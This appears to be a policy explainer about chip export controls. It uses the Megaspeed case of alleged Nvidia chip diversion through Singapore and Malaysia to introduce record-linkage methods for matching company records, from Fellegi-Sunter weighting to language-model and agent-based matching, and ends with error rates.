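Megaspeed International, a Singapore company whose purchases of Nvidia chips led to much of the recent pressure on Malaysia, shows what these records can reveal. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, a subsidiary of the Chinese games company 7Road. In March 2023 a shell company in the British Virgin Islands bought it, and it took the name Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China*. The shell company was called Huang Le Limited, after Huang Le, who became Megaspeed's managing director. Swiftdata, a Singapore company registered in October 2023, took over late that year and now owns all the shares, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, identifies Swiftdata's owner as Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who also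 runs Megaspeed.

Based on these filings, Megaspeed passes the ultimate-parent test because its parent is in Singapore. Nvidia reached the same conclusion. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a New York Times investigation republished by ABS News Service, quotes Nvidia's finding that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China, "with no China shareholders". 7Road's shareholders include the Chinese central government, and the Times notes that Megaspeed's purchases would have been illegal if it had still been a Chinese subsidiary.

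The filings can't show whether the 2023 sales changed who makes the decisions. Swiftdata took over within weeks of BIS announcing the ultimate-parent test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The timing is suspicious but not proof, especially since Megaspeed had already left 7Road in the spring.

The filings are also a poor guide to Huang's role. They show her leaving the post of managing director in 2023, after eight months. But Megaspeed has said she officially left the company in August 2025, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026). She apparently stayed for almost two years in a role that the list of officers didn't record. Culper Research, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, cited employees who said she still ran the company. Culper stood to gain from bad news about Nvidia, so that claim needs better support.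 CNA also calls her the controlling shareholder, which the filings described elsewhere don't support.

#### The money

Khaleej Times reports that Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million. But it had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath. Its 2024 cash-flow statement recorded just $844,555 under investing activities, where companies normally record cash spent on servers. The published figures therefore don't show how the group paid for its equipment.

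Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, may be part of the answer. A single unnamed person familiar with the deal told reporters that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity. It isn't clear how much of that went to Megaspeed. In return, Apex received a claim on some of the companies' assets. There is firmer evidence for the claim on assets than for the amount paid, because corporate filings show that Apex holds a security interest in Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of 2024. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business.

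A tenant's advance payment isn't a shareholding, so Apex's stake in Speedmatrix under a 50% test would be zero. But a customer that has financed a supplier's equipment and can seize the business after a default may have more influence than many shareholders. The filings don't show whether Apex used that influence. The same source called such prepayments common between data centre companies and their customers. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

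#### The equipment

Speedmatrix appears in trade records as the buyer of the $4.8 billion worth of equipment that arrived up to February 2026, according to the Hindustan Times (2026), which cites the New York Times and records from ImportGenius. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, in customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia up to November 2025. The two totals cover different periods and countries, so neither confirms the other. CBS News gives a higher count of 240,000 chips, which it attributes to American investigators.

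The records also show that Aivres, a Californian company, sold most of the chips in the first year. The corporate-data firm WireScreen identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023, but Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is an American company. The 50% rule wouldn't have changed that, since it covers only foreign subsidiaries.

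Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed well before the shipments ended. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June. Yet in November, Speedmatrix received an Nvidia baseboard, the circuit board that carries the chips in a server, according to records cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). A server builder or reseller may have supplied it from existing stock, since a chip designer's decision not to sell doesn't immediately bind everyone who has its chips.

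Import records can't show whether the chips stayed in the country. Bloomberg found that the number imported didn't match the data centres it could identify, though it had no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Nvidia says it inspected the sites several times and found all the chips there. Malaysian customs is now checking for unlawful re-exports, and Singapore is investigating whether servers declared as bound for Malaysia went elsewhere.

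#### Visits and denials

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no evidence of illegal transfers. The ministry disputed part of this in November 2026, saying that its visits were routine monitoring and should not be taken as clearing the company. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, which could be good evidence if the firm publishes its counting method.

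When journalists visited Megaspeed's Singapore headquarters, the Straits Times found a locked door and the New York Times found two people at work. An empty office is weak evidence, because a company that keeps its servers in other firms' data centres needs little office space. The Australian subsidiary looks stranger, because its listed director sells newspapers more than 400 miles from its Sydney address, and his father told reporters he had never heard of Megaspeed.

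Business partners' filings can also help identify the company behind a purchase. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* (2026) reports that Crescendo, a listed Malaysian property developer, identified a land buyer called MSFusion as a Megaspeed subsidiary in its stock-exchange announcements. A search for "Megaspeed" in the Malaysian register might never have turned up MSFusion. Crescendo also announced that MSFusion had fallen behind on payments of about 226 million ringgit (some $55 million) in August 2026 and had settled the debt by 9 September. It did not disclose where the money came from.

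#### The listing of November 2026

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put seven companies on the Entity List: Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Alibaba's Apex and three others linked to Megaspeed. They now need licences for American goods, which BIS will refuse by default. The department can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy, so a listing doesn't establish that the company broke the law. In this case the department cited the risk of chips reaching unauthorised users.

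Because the 50% rule was suspended, the department had to name each company. All seven are in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. But The Business Times reports that in 2024 Megaspeed also held majority or full stakes in companies in Indonesia, Australia and the United States. If it still does, the listing doesn't automatically restrict any of them. If the 50% rule returns on 10 January, it would immediately cover the Indonesian and Australian companies, but not the American one.

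## How are records matched when they share no identifier?

The November listing named Megaspeed and six related companies, but an official looking for them in customs files or cloud accounts usually has only names and addresses to search with. Record linkage means deciding which records in different datasets refer to the same person, company or object. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1950s, mostly to combine censuses, business lists and medical records, and much of what they learned also applies to finding chip buyers.

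A linkage program can join records of different companies (a false match) or fail to join records of the same company (a missed match). Stricter rules reduce false matches but usually cause more missed ones.

Suppose Malaysian officials obtain a list of chip buyers and want to find each one in a directory of 100,000 Malaysian companies. One buyer is QML Compute, the subsidiary of the fictional Quillmere group. A program would clean the names, choose which pairs of records to compare, score each pair's similarity, decide which pairs match, and group the matching records.

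### Cleaning the names

Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage*, a US Census Bureau guide, calls splitting names and addresses into their parts the most crucial step in computerised linkage. For example, a program splits "1423 East Main Road" into a number, a direction, a street name and a street type so that it can compare each part with the same part of another address. The program also replaces common words with a standard form, such as CORP for "Corporation".

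*Fast Record Linkage for Company Entities* (Gschwind, Miksovic and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that IBM built for company names. It removes accents and legal forms such as "Inc." or "GmbH", and joins single letters so that "Q.M.L." becomes "qml". Accents can make two spellings of the same name look very different when they are compared by two-letter pieces. "Téléski" and "teleski" have ten distinct pieces between them and share only two.

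The system also picks out a short name, the most distinctive part of the full name. It would take "ZUMU" from "ZUMU Holdings Pty Ltd" and "ZUMU Foods Pty Ltd". The rarest word in the full name is usually a good guide, since it was part of the short name 94.6% of the time in the group's data from Wikipedia.

| Name in the record | After cleaning | Distinctive part |
|---|---|---|
| QML Compute Sdn. Bhd. | qml compute | qml |
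| Q.M.L. Computing | qml computing | qml |
| Quillmere Compute Malaysia | quillmere compute malaysia | quillmere |
| Quillmere Labs, Inc., trading as Quillmere AI | quillmere labs; quillmere ai | quillmere |
| Northlight Research LLC | northlight research | northlight |

Cleaning also removes information. "Sdn. Bhd." marks a Malaysian private company and "Pte. Ltd." a Singapore one, so a program that deletes both would treat QML Compute Sdn. Bhd. and any company called QML Compute Pte. Ltd. as the same name. Moving the legal form into its own field is safer. Short names have the same weakness. Three German companies in the IBM data are all shortened to "SUNSELEX", which helps find candidates but can't show which of the three bought something.

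A single field can also contain two organisations, such as a recipient "care of" a freight forwarder. *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers* (Kallipoliti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes AffRo, a program that handles this problem in the affiliations scientists put on their papers. AffRo splits the text at commas and similar marks, drops the parts that contain no word typical of an institution, and looks up each remaining part separately. With a different list of words, the same approach should work on customs fields.

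### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparing every record with every other quickly becomes impractical. In Winkler's example, two lists, each of 300,000 businesses, make 90 billion pairs. Comparing only businesses with the same postal code, a shortcut called blocking, reduces that to 30 million.

Blocking on postal code would fail for QML Compute, because its customs filing has a warehouse address and its register entry has an office address. The program would never compare the two records, so better scoring could not recover the match. Analysts therefore tend to block in several ways, perhaps by postal code, first letters of the name and telephone number, and compare any pair that agrees on at least one. Blocking on the first letters would pair "qml compute" with "qml computing" but still miss "quillmere compute malaysia".

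The IBM system uses MinHash, which tends to put similar names in the same block even if they begin differently. It cuts each name into overlapping two-letter pieces, counting a space as a letter. The name "qml compute" has 10 pieces and "qml computing" has 12. Together they have 13 different pieces and share 9 of them, so their similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. The program then puts all possible pieces in a random order and records which of each name's pieces comes first. The chance that two names have the same first piece equals their similarity, *s*.

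One such test would be unreliable, so the program runs many. If it runs eight sets of three and compares two names whenever all three tests in any set agree, the chance of a comparison is

1 − (1 − s³)⁸

That gives 96% for the two QML names and only 6% for a pair with a similarity of 0.2.

Dasanaike (2026) suggests in *EnsembleLink* that the blocking field be matched approximately before it is used, so that a record from "Califronia" is still grouped with the Californian ones. This would help with misspelt Malaysian towns, but not with records that give the warehouse's town, spelt correctly.

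### Scoring similarity

The Jaro-Winkler score, a common measure of spelling similarity, runs from 0 to 1. It rises as more letters appear in nearly the same position in both names, falls if those letters are in a different order, and gets a bonus if the names start alike. "Qml compute" and "qml computing" score 0.936. By default, fastLink, a widely used linkage program, requires 0.94 for full agreement and 0.88 for partial agreement, so this pair would count as partial, just short of full agreement.

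Spelling can be a poor guide to identity. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) notes that "Robert" scores 0.97 against "Roberta" but only 0.50 against "Bob". In company names, generic words cause much of the problem. "Quillmere compute malaysia" shares 7 of 27 two-letter pieces with "qml compute", a similarity of 0.26. Velmory Compute, an unrelated fictional company, shares 7 of 17 with "qml compute", a similarity of 0.41. In both cases, every shared piece comes from the word "compute".

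### The Fellegi-Sunter method

An analyst could link any two records that agree on four of five fields. Such rules are easy to write, but they give a shared city the same weight as a shared web address, and Winkler complains that people who use them seldom measure the errors.

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, worked out how much each agreement should count. The method, still the standard one, uses two probabilities for each field:

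- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if both records belong to the same company.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees if they belong to different companies.

*The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a documentation page for the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage program Splink, describes *m* as a measure of data quality and *u* as a measure of coincidence. A web address field might have an *m* well below 1, because companies change their web addresses and clerks mistype them, but its *u* is tiny because unrelated companies almost never share one.

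The rest follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that two records match, after seeing some evidence, equal the earlier odds multiplied by how much likelier that evidence is for a match than for a non-match. That ratio is m/u when a field agrees and (1 − m)/(1 − u) when it disagrees. If errors and coincidences in one field are independent of those in another, the ratios can be multiplied together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

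weight when a field agrees = log₂(m/u)

weight when a field disagrees = log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

total = log₂(prior odds) + the sum of the weights

probability of a match = 2^total / (1 + 2^total)

Each extra point of weight doubles the odds. A missing field has a weight of zero.

#### A worked example

Suppose the buyer list has QML Compute, in Johor Bahru, founded in 2019. The directory has QML Compute Sdn. Bhd., also in Johor Bahru, but founded in 2023. The supplier may have recorded the year the Quillmere group was founded, or the two entries may be different companies.

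If exactly one of the directory's 100,000 companies is the buyer, the odds that any given entry is the right one start at about 1 in 100,000. They would be lower if the buyer might not be in the directory. The values of *m* and *u* below are illustrative.

| Evidence | m | u | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | | 1/100,000 | −16.6 |
| Name agrees | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.8 |
| City agrees | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | +4.0 |
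| Founding year disagrees | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.052 | −4.3 |
| Total | | | 0.0075 | −7.1 |

Odds of 0.0075 mean a probability of about 0.7%. The probability is this low, even though the two companies have the same name and city, because unrelated companies can match on both too. If one unrelated company in a thousand has an agreeing name, the directory contains about 100 of them, and around five will be in Johor Bahru. Almost all of those will have the wrong founding year, whereas the true match would have the wrong year only one time in twenty.

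Agreement on a rarer name would raise the probability of a match more, as Fellegi and Sunter point out. If only one unrelated company in 100,000 had an agreeing name, the same evidence would give a probability of 43%. Using one average *u* for both "QML" and "Global Technology" is a mistake.

Suppose both records also list the same web domain, with an *m* of 0.7 and a *u* of 0.0001. The ratio is 7,000 and the weight is +12.8. The total rises to +5.7, the odds to 52.5, and the probability to about 98%.

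#### Two thresholds

The program links pairs whose match probability is above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and sends the rest to a reviewer. With thresholds of 95% and 5%, it would accept the pair with the shared domain and reject the pair without it. If the domain was unknown and the founding year was missing rather than different, the probability would be 13%, and the reviewer would have to look for more information or call the company.

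Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen limits on the two kinds of error, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for people to review. The proof assumes that *m* and *u* are correct. In practice, analysts often set the thresholds after looking through some of the pairs, a process that *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls subjective.

Manual review can be slow. Winkler reports that clerks spent 6,500 hours reviewing possible duplicates in a mailing list of six million records for the 1992 US Census of Agriculture. A list of large chip buyers would be far shorter, so a government could set its thresholds far apart and have people check many more of the doubtful cases.

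### Estimating the probabilities without known matches

Officials rarely have a set of true matches from which to measure *m* and *u*. Fellegi and Sunter showed that the records themselves can be enough. Three fields that each agree or disagree can produce eight patterns. The share of pairs with any given pattern is

P(match) × P(pattern if match) + P(non-match) × P(pattern if non-match)

The eight shares add up to one, so any seven of them determine the eighth. There are also seven unknowns: three values of *m*, three of *u*, and the overall share of pairs that match. Under the independence assumption, an analyst can solve for all seven.

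With more fields, programs usually use the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts with a guess at *m* and *u* and calculates each pair's probability of being a match. It then recalculates *m* and *u* from all the pairs, counting a pair with a 98% probability as 0.98 of a match and 0.02 of a non-match. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing much. Jaro used the algorithm to match records from a 1985 test census in Tampa, Florida, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020).

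The algorithm works because true matches tend to agree on several fields at once, which distinguishes them from unrelated pairs. But records of different companies can also agree. Sister companies often share an address, a telephone number and part of a name, and hundreds of unrelated companies may share the address of the firm that registered them. The algorithm could easily mistake one of those clusters for the true matches, so some of its results are worth checking by hand.

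*u* is easier to estimate than *m*. Two records picked at random almost never belong to the same company, so the share of random pairs that agree on a field is a good estimate of that field's *u*.

### When fields depend on each other

Suppose the directory also lists each company's state and telephone area code. Two companies in Johor Bahru will almost always agree on both, so these matches add essentially no new information. If the program treats the two fields as independent, each with a ratio of 16, the odds for the pair without the web domain still rise from 0.0075 to 1.92, and the probability rises from under 1% to 66%.

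Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* gives city and postcode as an example of this problem, and says it is worst when all the fields are closely related. It also says Splink isn't designed for a table containing only company names. A customs record with a name and a vague address is not much better suited to it.

The 98% result has a similar flaw that is harder to spot. Names and web domains are related, because sister companies often share both. Suppose different companies with agreeing names share a domain one time in 50 rather than one time in 10,000. The ratio then falls from 7,000 to 35, and the probability from 98% to 21%. The shared domain is still good evidence that the buyer belongs to the Quillmere group, but it is weak evidence about which subsidiary bought the chips.

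When two fields are related, an analyst can drop one or combine them into a single comparison. An analyst can also use statistical models that estimate how often fields agree together, such as the log-linear models that *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) mentions. These models have more numbers to estimate, which is hard when there are few true matches.

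### Language models that have learned companies' aliases

Dasanaike's program, EnsembleLink, matches records using language models. From very large collections of text, these models have learned connections that comparing letters would not reveal, such as that "OKC" is Oklahoma City. An embedding model turns each record into a list of numbers, and records with similar meanings get similar lists. A reranker takes two records together and scores how well they match. An early version of the program matched Airlines for America to Air Transport Association of America, the group's name until 2011.

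The October 2026 version would process the buyer list like this:

1. It turns each record into one line of text with labelled fields, such as "name=QML Compute | city=Johor Bahru".
2. For each buyer, the embedding model finds the 30 directory entries closest in meaning. A separate search finds the 30 that share the most short sequences of letters. Together they make a list of at most 60 candidates, so the program doesn't need a blocking field.
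3. Four scorers rate every candidate. One averages two rerankers, one uses the embeddings, and two compare spelling. The program adjusts the embedding score so that entries resembling almost everything don't keep winning.
4. The program puts the scores on a common scale and notes each scorer's favourite. The most common favourite is the consensus.
5. Across the whole buyer list, it calculates how often each scorer's favourite was the consensus, and squares that share to get the scorer's weight. A scorer that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 0.81, and one that agrees 30% of the time gets 0.09.
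6. It adds up the weighted scores and selects the candidate with the highest total.

By default, the program matches every buyer to an entry in the directory, even if the buyer isn't listed there. A buyer list will include foreign companies, so officials should set a minimum score below which the program leaves a buyer unmatched.

Weighting the scorers by how much they agree avoids the need for known matches, but it assumes that they agree because they are right. If they all tend to score a famous company above an obscure one with a similar name, the program will give them more weight for making the same mistake.

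Learned knowledge probably helps most with well-known companies. One test pair is "Wistron" in "Taiwan, Province of China" and "Wistron Corporation" in "Taiwan", which is an easy match for a model trained on text about Wistron. A new private subsidiary like QML Compute may not appear in any training text, in which case a model could not have learned that QML stands for Quillmere. Dasanaike also found that none of the methods he tried could reliably match acronyms. Language models therefore offer the smallest advantage with obscure companies, which are the ones that most worry export officials.

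EnsembleLink runs entirely on the user's own computer. Another program, fuzzylink, sends records to an outside company, uses its commercial language model to judge sample pairs, and learns from the results. An agency with confidential export filings would need to check whether it may share them this way. Dasanaike still recommends the older Fellegi-Sunter programs for records with several clean fields in a common format.

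### Agents that search for a match

An AI agent can look for information that neither record contains. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, needed to match business customers of the software platform GitHub to a database of employers without a shared identifier. A conventional program first removed legal suffixes from the names and looked for identical ones, which matched about 64% of the accounts.

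For the rest, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for each company's LinkedIn page by name and country. If it found nothing useful, it dropped suffixes, changed the word order or tried part of the name. It also noted possible problems, such as a name change or a page that belonged to a parent company. A second agent rated each proposed match on name similarity, country and whether the employee count was plausible. Raymond and Dillon kept matches rated high or medium, and a person repaired broken links.

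They then discarded any match in which the company had fewer employees than GitHub licences. A similar test would be risky for chip buyers, because Megaspeed had hardly anyone at its headquarters when it bought billions of dollars' worth of equipment. A large order from a tiny company should be investigated further, but it shouldn't rule out the match.

Agents can also check matches that another program has proposed. Dasanaike gave an agent a sample of 100 proposed matches, each pairing a name in its original language with an English one. The agent gave no verdict on about a third, mostly obscure organisations or names that several people or places share. That seems right, since an official can then look into those cases.

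A web search finds an alias only if somebody has published it. Companies also write their own websites, so if a page describes QML Compute as part of Quillmere, the agent still needs to check that claim against a register.

### Chinese names and changed names

A mainland Chinese company's legal name is in Chinese characters. The company usually chooses the English name on its invoices, and that name may vary between documents. The server maker Inspur, for example, is 浪潮 in Chinese. In Latin letters, those characters are spelled "Langchao", which has almost nothing in common with "Inspur".

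Converting characters to Latin letters also makes different names look the same. 华新, 华信 and 华鑫 all become "Huaxin" once the tone marks are gone. A Hong Kong company may instead write 华 as "Wah". If both records include the original characters, a program should compare those first.

Many Chinese company names start with a place and end with an industry and a legal form, which makes it hard to pick out the distinctive part. For example, Gschwind and colleagues want their system to shorten both "Yunhe County Jincheng Arts & Crafts Gifts Factory" and "Yunhe County Jincheng Wood Industry Co., Ltd." to "Yunhe County Jincheng". Without the place, the short name would be "Jincheng", which unrelated companies in other counties could easily share.

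EnsembleLink gives its embedding model and rerankers the original text and converts it to Latin letters only to compare spelling. After Dasanaike removed this conversion in a test on names in six languages, the spelling scorers seldom agreed with the consensus, and their combined share of the weight fell automatically from about 26% to 6%.

Name changes can cause missed matches even within one language. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until 2023, so a search for "Megaspeed" in records from 2022 would miss it. A renamed company is still the same legal entity and normally keeps its registration number. Many registers also list former names with dates, so a program should compare the name on each transaction with the names companies used at the time.

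A merger is different because one legal entity may absorb another. If an organisation has closed, AffRo returns its successor. That makes sense for linking scientific papers to universities, but applied to chip sales, it could assign a purchase to a company that didn't exist when the sale took place.

### Matching a company or finding its group

Finding the members of a corporate group requires different evidence from matching a single company. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Robust Group Linkage*, using American business chains. Branches of a chain have different addresses, often different telephone numbers, and sometimes different names. Among 19,225 listings for the US Postal Service, the researchers found 12,345 different names. A program that treated every difference as evidence against a link would wrongly split a chain into separate groups.

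They look instead for strong evidence, meaning values that many members share and outsiders rarely use, such as a main telephone number or a web domain. A number that only two listings share is weaker evidence because one of the listings may be wrong. Their program first forms small "cores" of records that almost certainly belong together. It then uses the cores' main telephone numbers and domains to add more records, without penalising differences in local details.

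In the worked example, the different founding years counted heavily against a match. If the question were instead whether both records belong to the Quillmere group, the years would hardly matter and the shared domain would matter a great deal. The group name and domain would probably also link Quillmere Labs to the group. But no matching method can find Northlight, the subsidiary that rents chips, because its record has nothing in common with the others. Linking it to the group requires information about its owners.

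Exact links and links to a parent organisation are easy to confuse. The experts who built AffRo's test data labelled 379 links as exact and 1,096 as parent links. Raymond and Dillon merged 82 duplicates in which a parent and a subsidiary led to the same LinkedIn page, which suited their study of employment across whole firms. A government needs to store the two kinds separately, because New York's revenue test applies to a group but a licence application comes from a particular company.

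### How one wrong link can merge two companies

The Fellegi-Sunter method evaluates each pair of records separately. To group the records by company, a program commonly treats records A and C as a match if A matches B and B matches C. This inference is valid as long as every link is right.

Li and colleagues give the example of two unrelated restaurant chains, in Alabama and Texas, that are both called Taco Casa. One Alabama listing mistakenly included the Texas chain's web address as well as its own. A program that joined listings with similar names and a shared telephone number or web address would merge the two chains because of that one mistake.

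The same could happen at a warehouse in Johor. Suppose a fictional company called QM Computing Supplies uses the same warehouse as QML Compute:

```
QML Compute Sdn. Bhd.               (company register)
        |   similar name
Q.M.L. Computing, Johor warehouse   (customs)
        |   similar name, same address   <- wrong link
QM Computing, Johor warehouse       (customs)
        |   similar name
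QM Computing Supplies Sdn. Bhd.     (company register)
```

Each link looks plausible, but the records at the top and bottom belong to different companies. If QML Compute has five records and QM Computing Supplies has four, the wrong link in the middle creates 20 false matches, and the program adds the two companies' chips together. The risk grows with the length of the chain. If each link has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of ten links has only an 82% chance of containing no mistake.

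A program can guard against this by directly comparing the records at the two ends. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out that the results for some pairs often determine the result for another. If the direct comparison contradicts them, at least one link is probably wrong. Two different registration numbers from the same register are an even clearer sign of a wrong link.

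The cores that Li and colleagues use offer further protection, because a core has to stay connected even without a few of its records. One bad listing alone therefore can't join two cores. In the warehouse example, the program would need more than one pair of customs records to merge the companies.

Dasanaike describes another safeguard, which limits each record to one match. The program accepts the highest-scoring pair, sets both records aside, and continues down the list. This works for matching a buyer list to a directory if neither contains duplicates. It would fail with customs filings, where dozens of shipments may belong to one company. The program would have to leave most of them unmatched or assign them to the wrong company.

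None of these safeguards will catch every mistake, so officials should keep the original records and the evidence for each link. If they overwrite four records with one entry for "QML", they may be unable to separate the two companies later.

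## How often does matching go wrong, and what follows?

A false match can bring a fine or a refused shipment to the wrong company, while a missed match can leave a developer unregulated. Researchers measure how often a linkage program makes these mistakes with two figures:

precision = correct links ÷ all links the program makes

recall = correct links ÷ all true links

Suppose 100 chip buyers each have one entry in a company directory. A program links 90 of the buyers to entries, and 81 of the links are correct. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%.

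Published tests often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is about 85%. A program with 81% precision and 90% recall would have the same F1 score, but an agency deciding whom to fine would much prefer the program with 90% precision.

### Tests on company records

In October 2026, Dasanaike tested his language-model program, EnsembleLink, against fuzzylink, Splink and fastLink. In one test, each program had to decide whether two records described the same company, given a name, country, city and founding year for each. Another test used names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. For each name, the programs had to find the English version in a list of 10,000.

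| Program | F1, company pairs | F1, company pairs with the most added errors | F1, names across six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink | 94.9% | 95.5% | 66.6% |
| EnsembleLink | 87.6% | 85.9% | 75.9% |
| Jaro-Winkler spelling score alone | 81.8% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| Splink | 81.1% | 78.7% | 3.7% |
| fastLink | 77.1% | 65.0% | 5.5% |

Fuzzylink had an advantage in these tests because its commercial language model labelled some of the test pairs directly. When it learned from separate data instead, its score on the names fell to 49.3%. Splink and fastLink had a disadvantage on the names because they compared the original scripts, most of which share no letters with English. The spelling score did better largely because Dasanaike first converted the names to Latin letters.

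The company records have roughly the fields that a list of chip buyers might have, but the programs only had to judge pairs that somebody had already put together. An agency would first have to find the right candidate in a large directory. The names test includes that search, but it mixes organisations with people and places, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the programs would match Chinese company names.

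Dasanaike also removed the correct match for a fifth of the names. EnsembleLink still wrongly linked 34% of those names, fuzzylink 29%, and Splink and fastLink 88%. The programs could easily make the same mistake with the foreign companies on Malaysia's list of chip buyers.

In an earlier test, Dasanaike matched organisations that had filed briefs in American court cases to campaign-finance records. EnsembleLink got 96.1% right, his version of fuzzylink 92.2%, and fastLink 28.2%. The test covered only about 100 organisations, all of which had a match. Language models also had an advantage because groups that file court briefs tend to be better known than a new subsidiary that buys chips.

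IBM's company matcher shows how misleading a single headline figure can be. In 2019, Gschwind and colleagues reported recall of 91%, compared with 73% for older approaches, but the two figures come from different tests:

| Test | IBM's system | Apache Solr, a search engine | Identical names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen Swiss companies | 91% recall, 65% precision | 72% recall, 41% precision | 57% recall, 100% precision |
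| IBM's accounting records | 89% recall, 89% precision | 73% recall, 73% precision | 28% recall, 100% precision |
| Names taken from news articles | 64% recall, 58% precision | 42% recall, 42% precision | 33% recall, 37% precision |

More than a third of the links that IBM's system made for Swiss companies were wrong. It tried to match every company, including 114 that had no match in the other database. The news test is probably the closest to matching a customs record with a misspelt name and a warehouse address, because the system had only the company's name to work with. Linking identical names found over half of the Swiss matches without a mistake, so an agency could sensibly start with that and use the harder methods for the rest.

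Spelling methods can also appear very accurate when the variations are simple. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (2025) reports accuracy above 92% for such methods on Portuguese legal entities with variations such as misspellings and missing punctuation, though abbreviations remained difficult. Libgober and Jerzak's *Linking Datasets on Organizations Using Half A Billion Open Collaborated Records* (2023) uses LinkedIn data to match names that look nothing alike, such as "Fannie Mae" and the mortgage company's full legal name. That should help with names that employees use in public, but a company set up only to hold chips may have no employees on LinkedIn.

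Small test files can also make a program look more precise than it is. QML Compute had about 100 lookalikes in the directory of 100,000 companies, but it would have only about one in a file of 1,000. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) describes a similar problem at PatentsView, a database that groups American patents by inventor. Simple calculations on test files suggested precision of nearly 100%, but the estimates were lower after adjusting for how the test inventors had been chosen. That study concerns people, who are easier to tell apart than companies in the same corporate group.

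### Finding the parent company

None of these studies linked AI developers to compute purchases, so there is no direct measure of how well such linking can be done. The closest evidence is a test of linking subsidiaries to their ultimate parents, from *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta built the test from 6.6 million records of US federal contract awards, in which suppliers state their ultimate parent. It has 54,864 pairs, a quarter of them true links, from 10,307 corporate families.

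| Names of the subsidiary and parent | Share of true links | Recall, best spelling method | Recall, small embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 55.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% | 64.3% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The spelling method found 67.3% of all the links, but almost none of those in the last group. Quillmere Labs would be in the middle group, because it shares a word with Quillmere Holdings. QML Compute and Northlight would be in the last group.

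Better scoring alone couldn't fix this. Gupta tried seven ways of choosing which pairs to compare, but all seven together selected only 6.8% of the links with no distinctive word in common. Addresses rarely helped, because only 5.9% of the parents had received a contract award themselves. The others were often holding companies, with no address in the data.

Most of these odd-looking links that Gupta checked appear to be real rather than mistakes by the suppliers. He compared 794 of them with the lists of subsidiaries that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission and confirmed 64.2%. When he compared the subsidiaries with other parents' lists, the rate was only 0.16%. Some of the unconfirmed links are probably real too, since companies can leave minor subsidiaries off those lists.

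The programs in Gupta's test used only the records they were given, and he didn't test large language models or agents that search the web. The results therefore strongly support looking up ownership, but they aren't evidence that the links can't be found. Chip buyers may still be harder to match than federal contractors, who have to name their parent company and can face legal consequences for a false answer.

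### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

High precision in a test doesn't guarantee high precision in practice, because most tests contain a much higher share of true matches than real files do. Suppose an agency checks 100,000 cloud customers to find those that belong to a developer covered by its rules, and only 50 do. Its program flags 90% of those 50 (its recall) and 1% of the other customers (its false-alarm rate).

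| | Covered | Not covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 1,000 | about 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 98,950 | about 98,955 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The program finds 45 of the 50 covered customers, but only 45 of its 1,045 alerts are correct, a precision of 4.3%. In a test file where half the customers were covered, the same program would have a precision of 99%. To have as many true alerts as false ones among the 100,000 customers, the program would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.045%, or one in 2,200.

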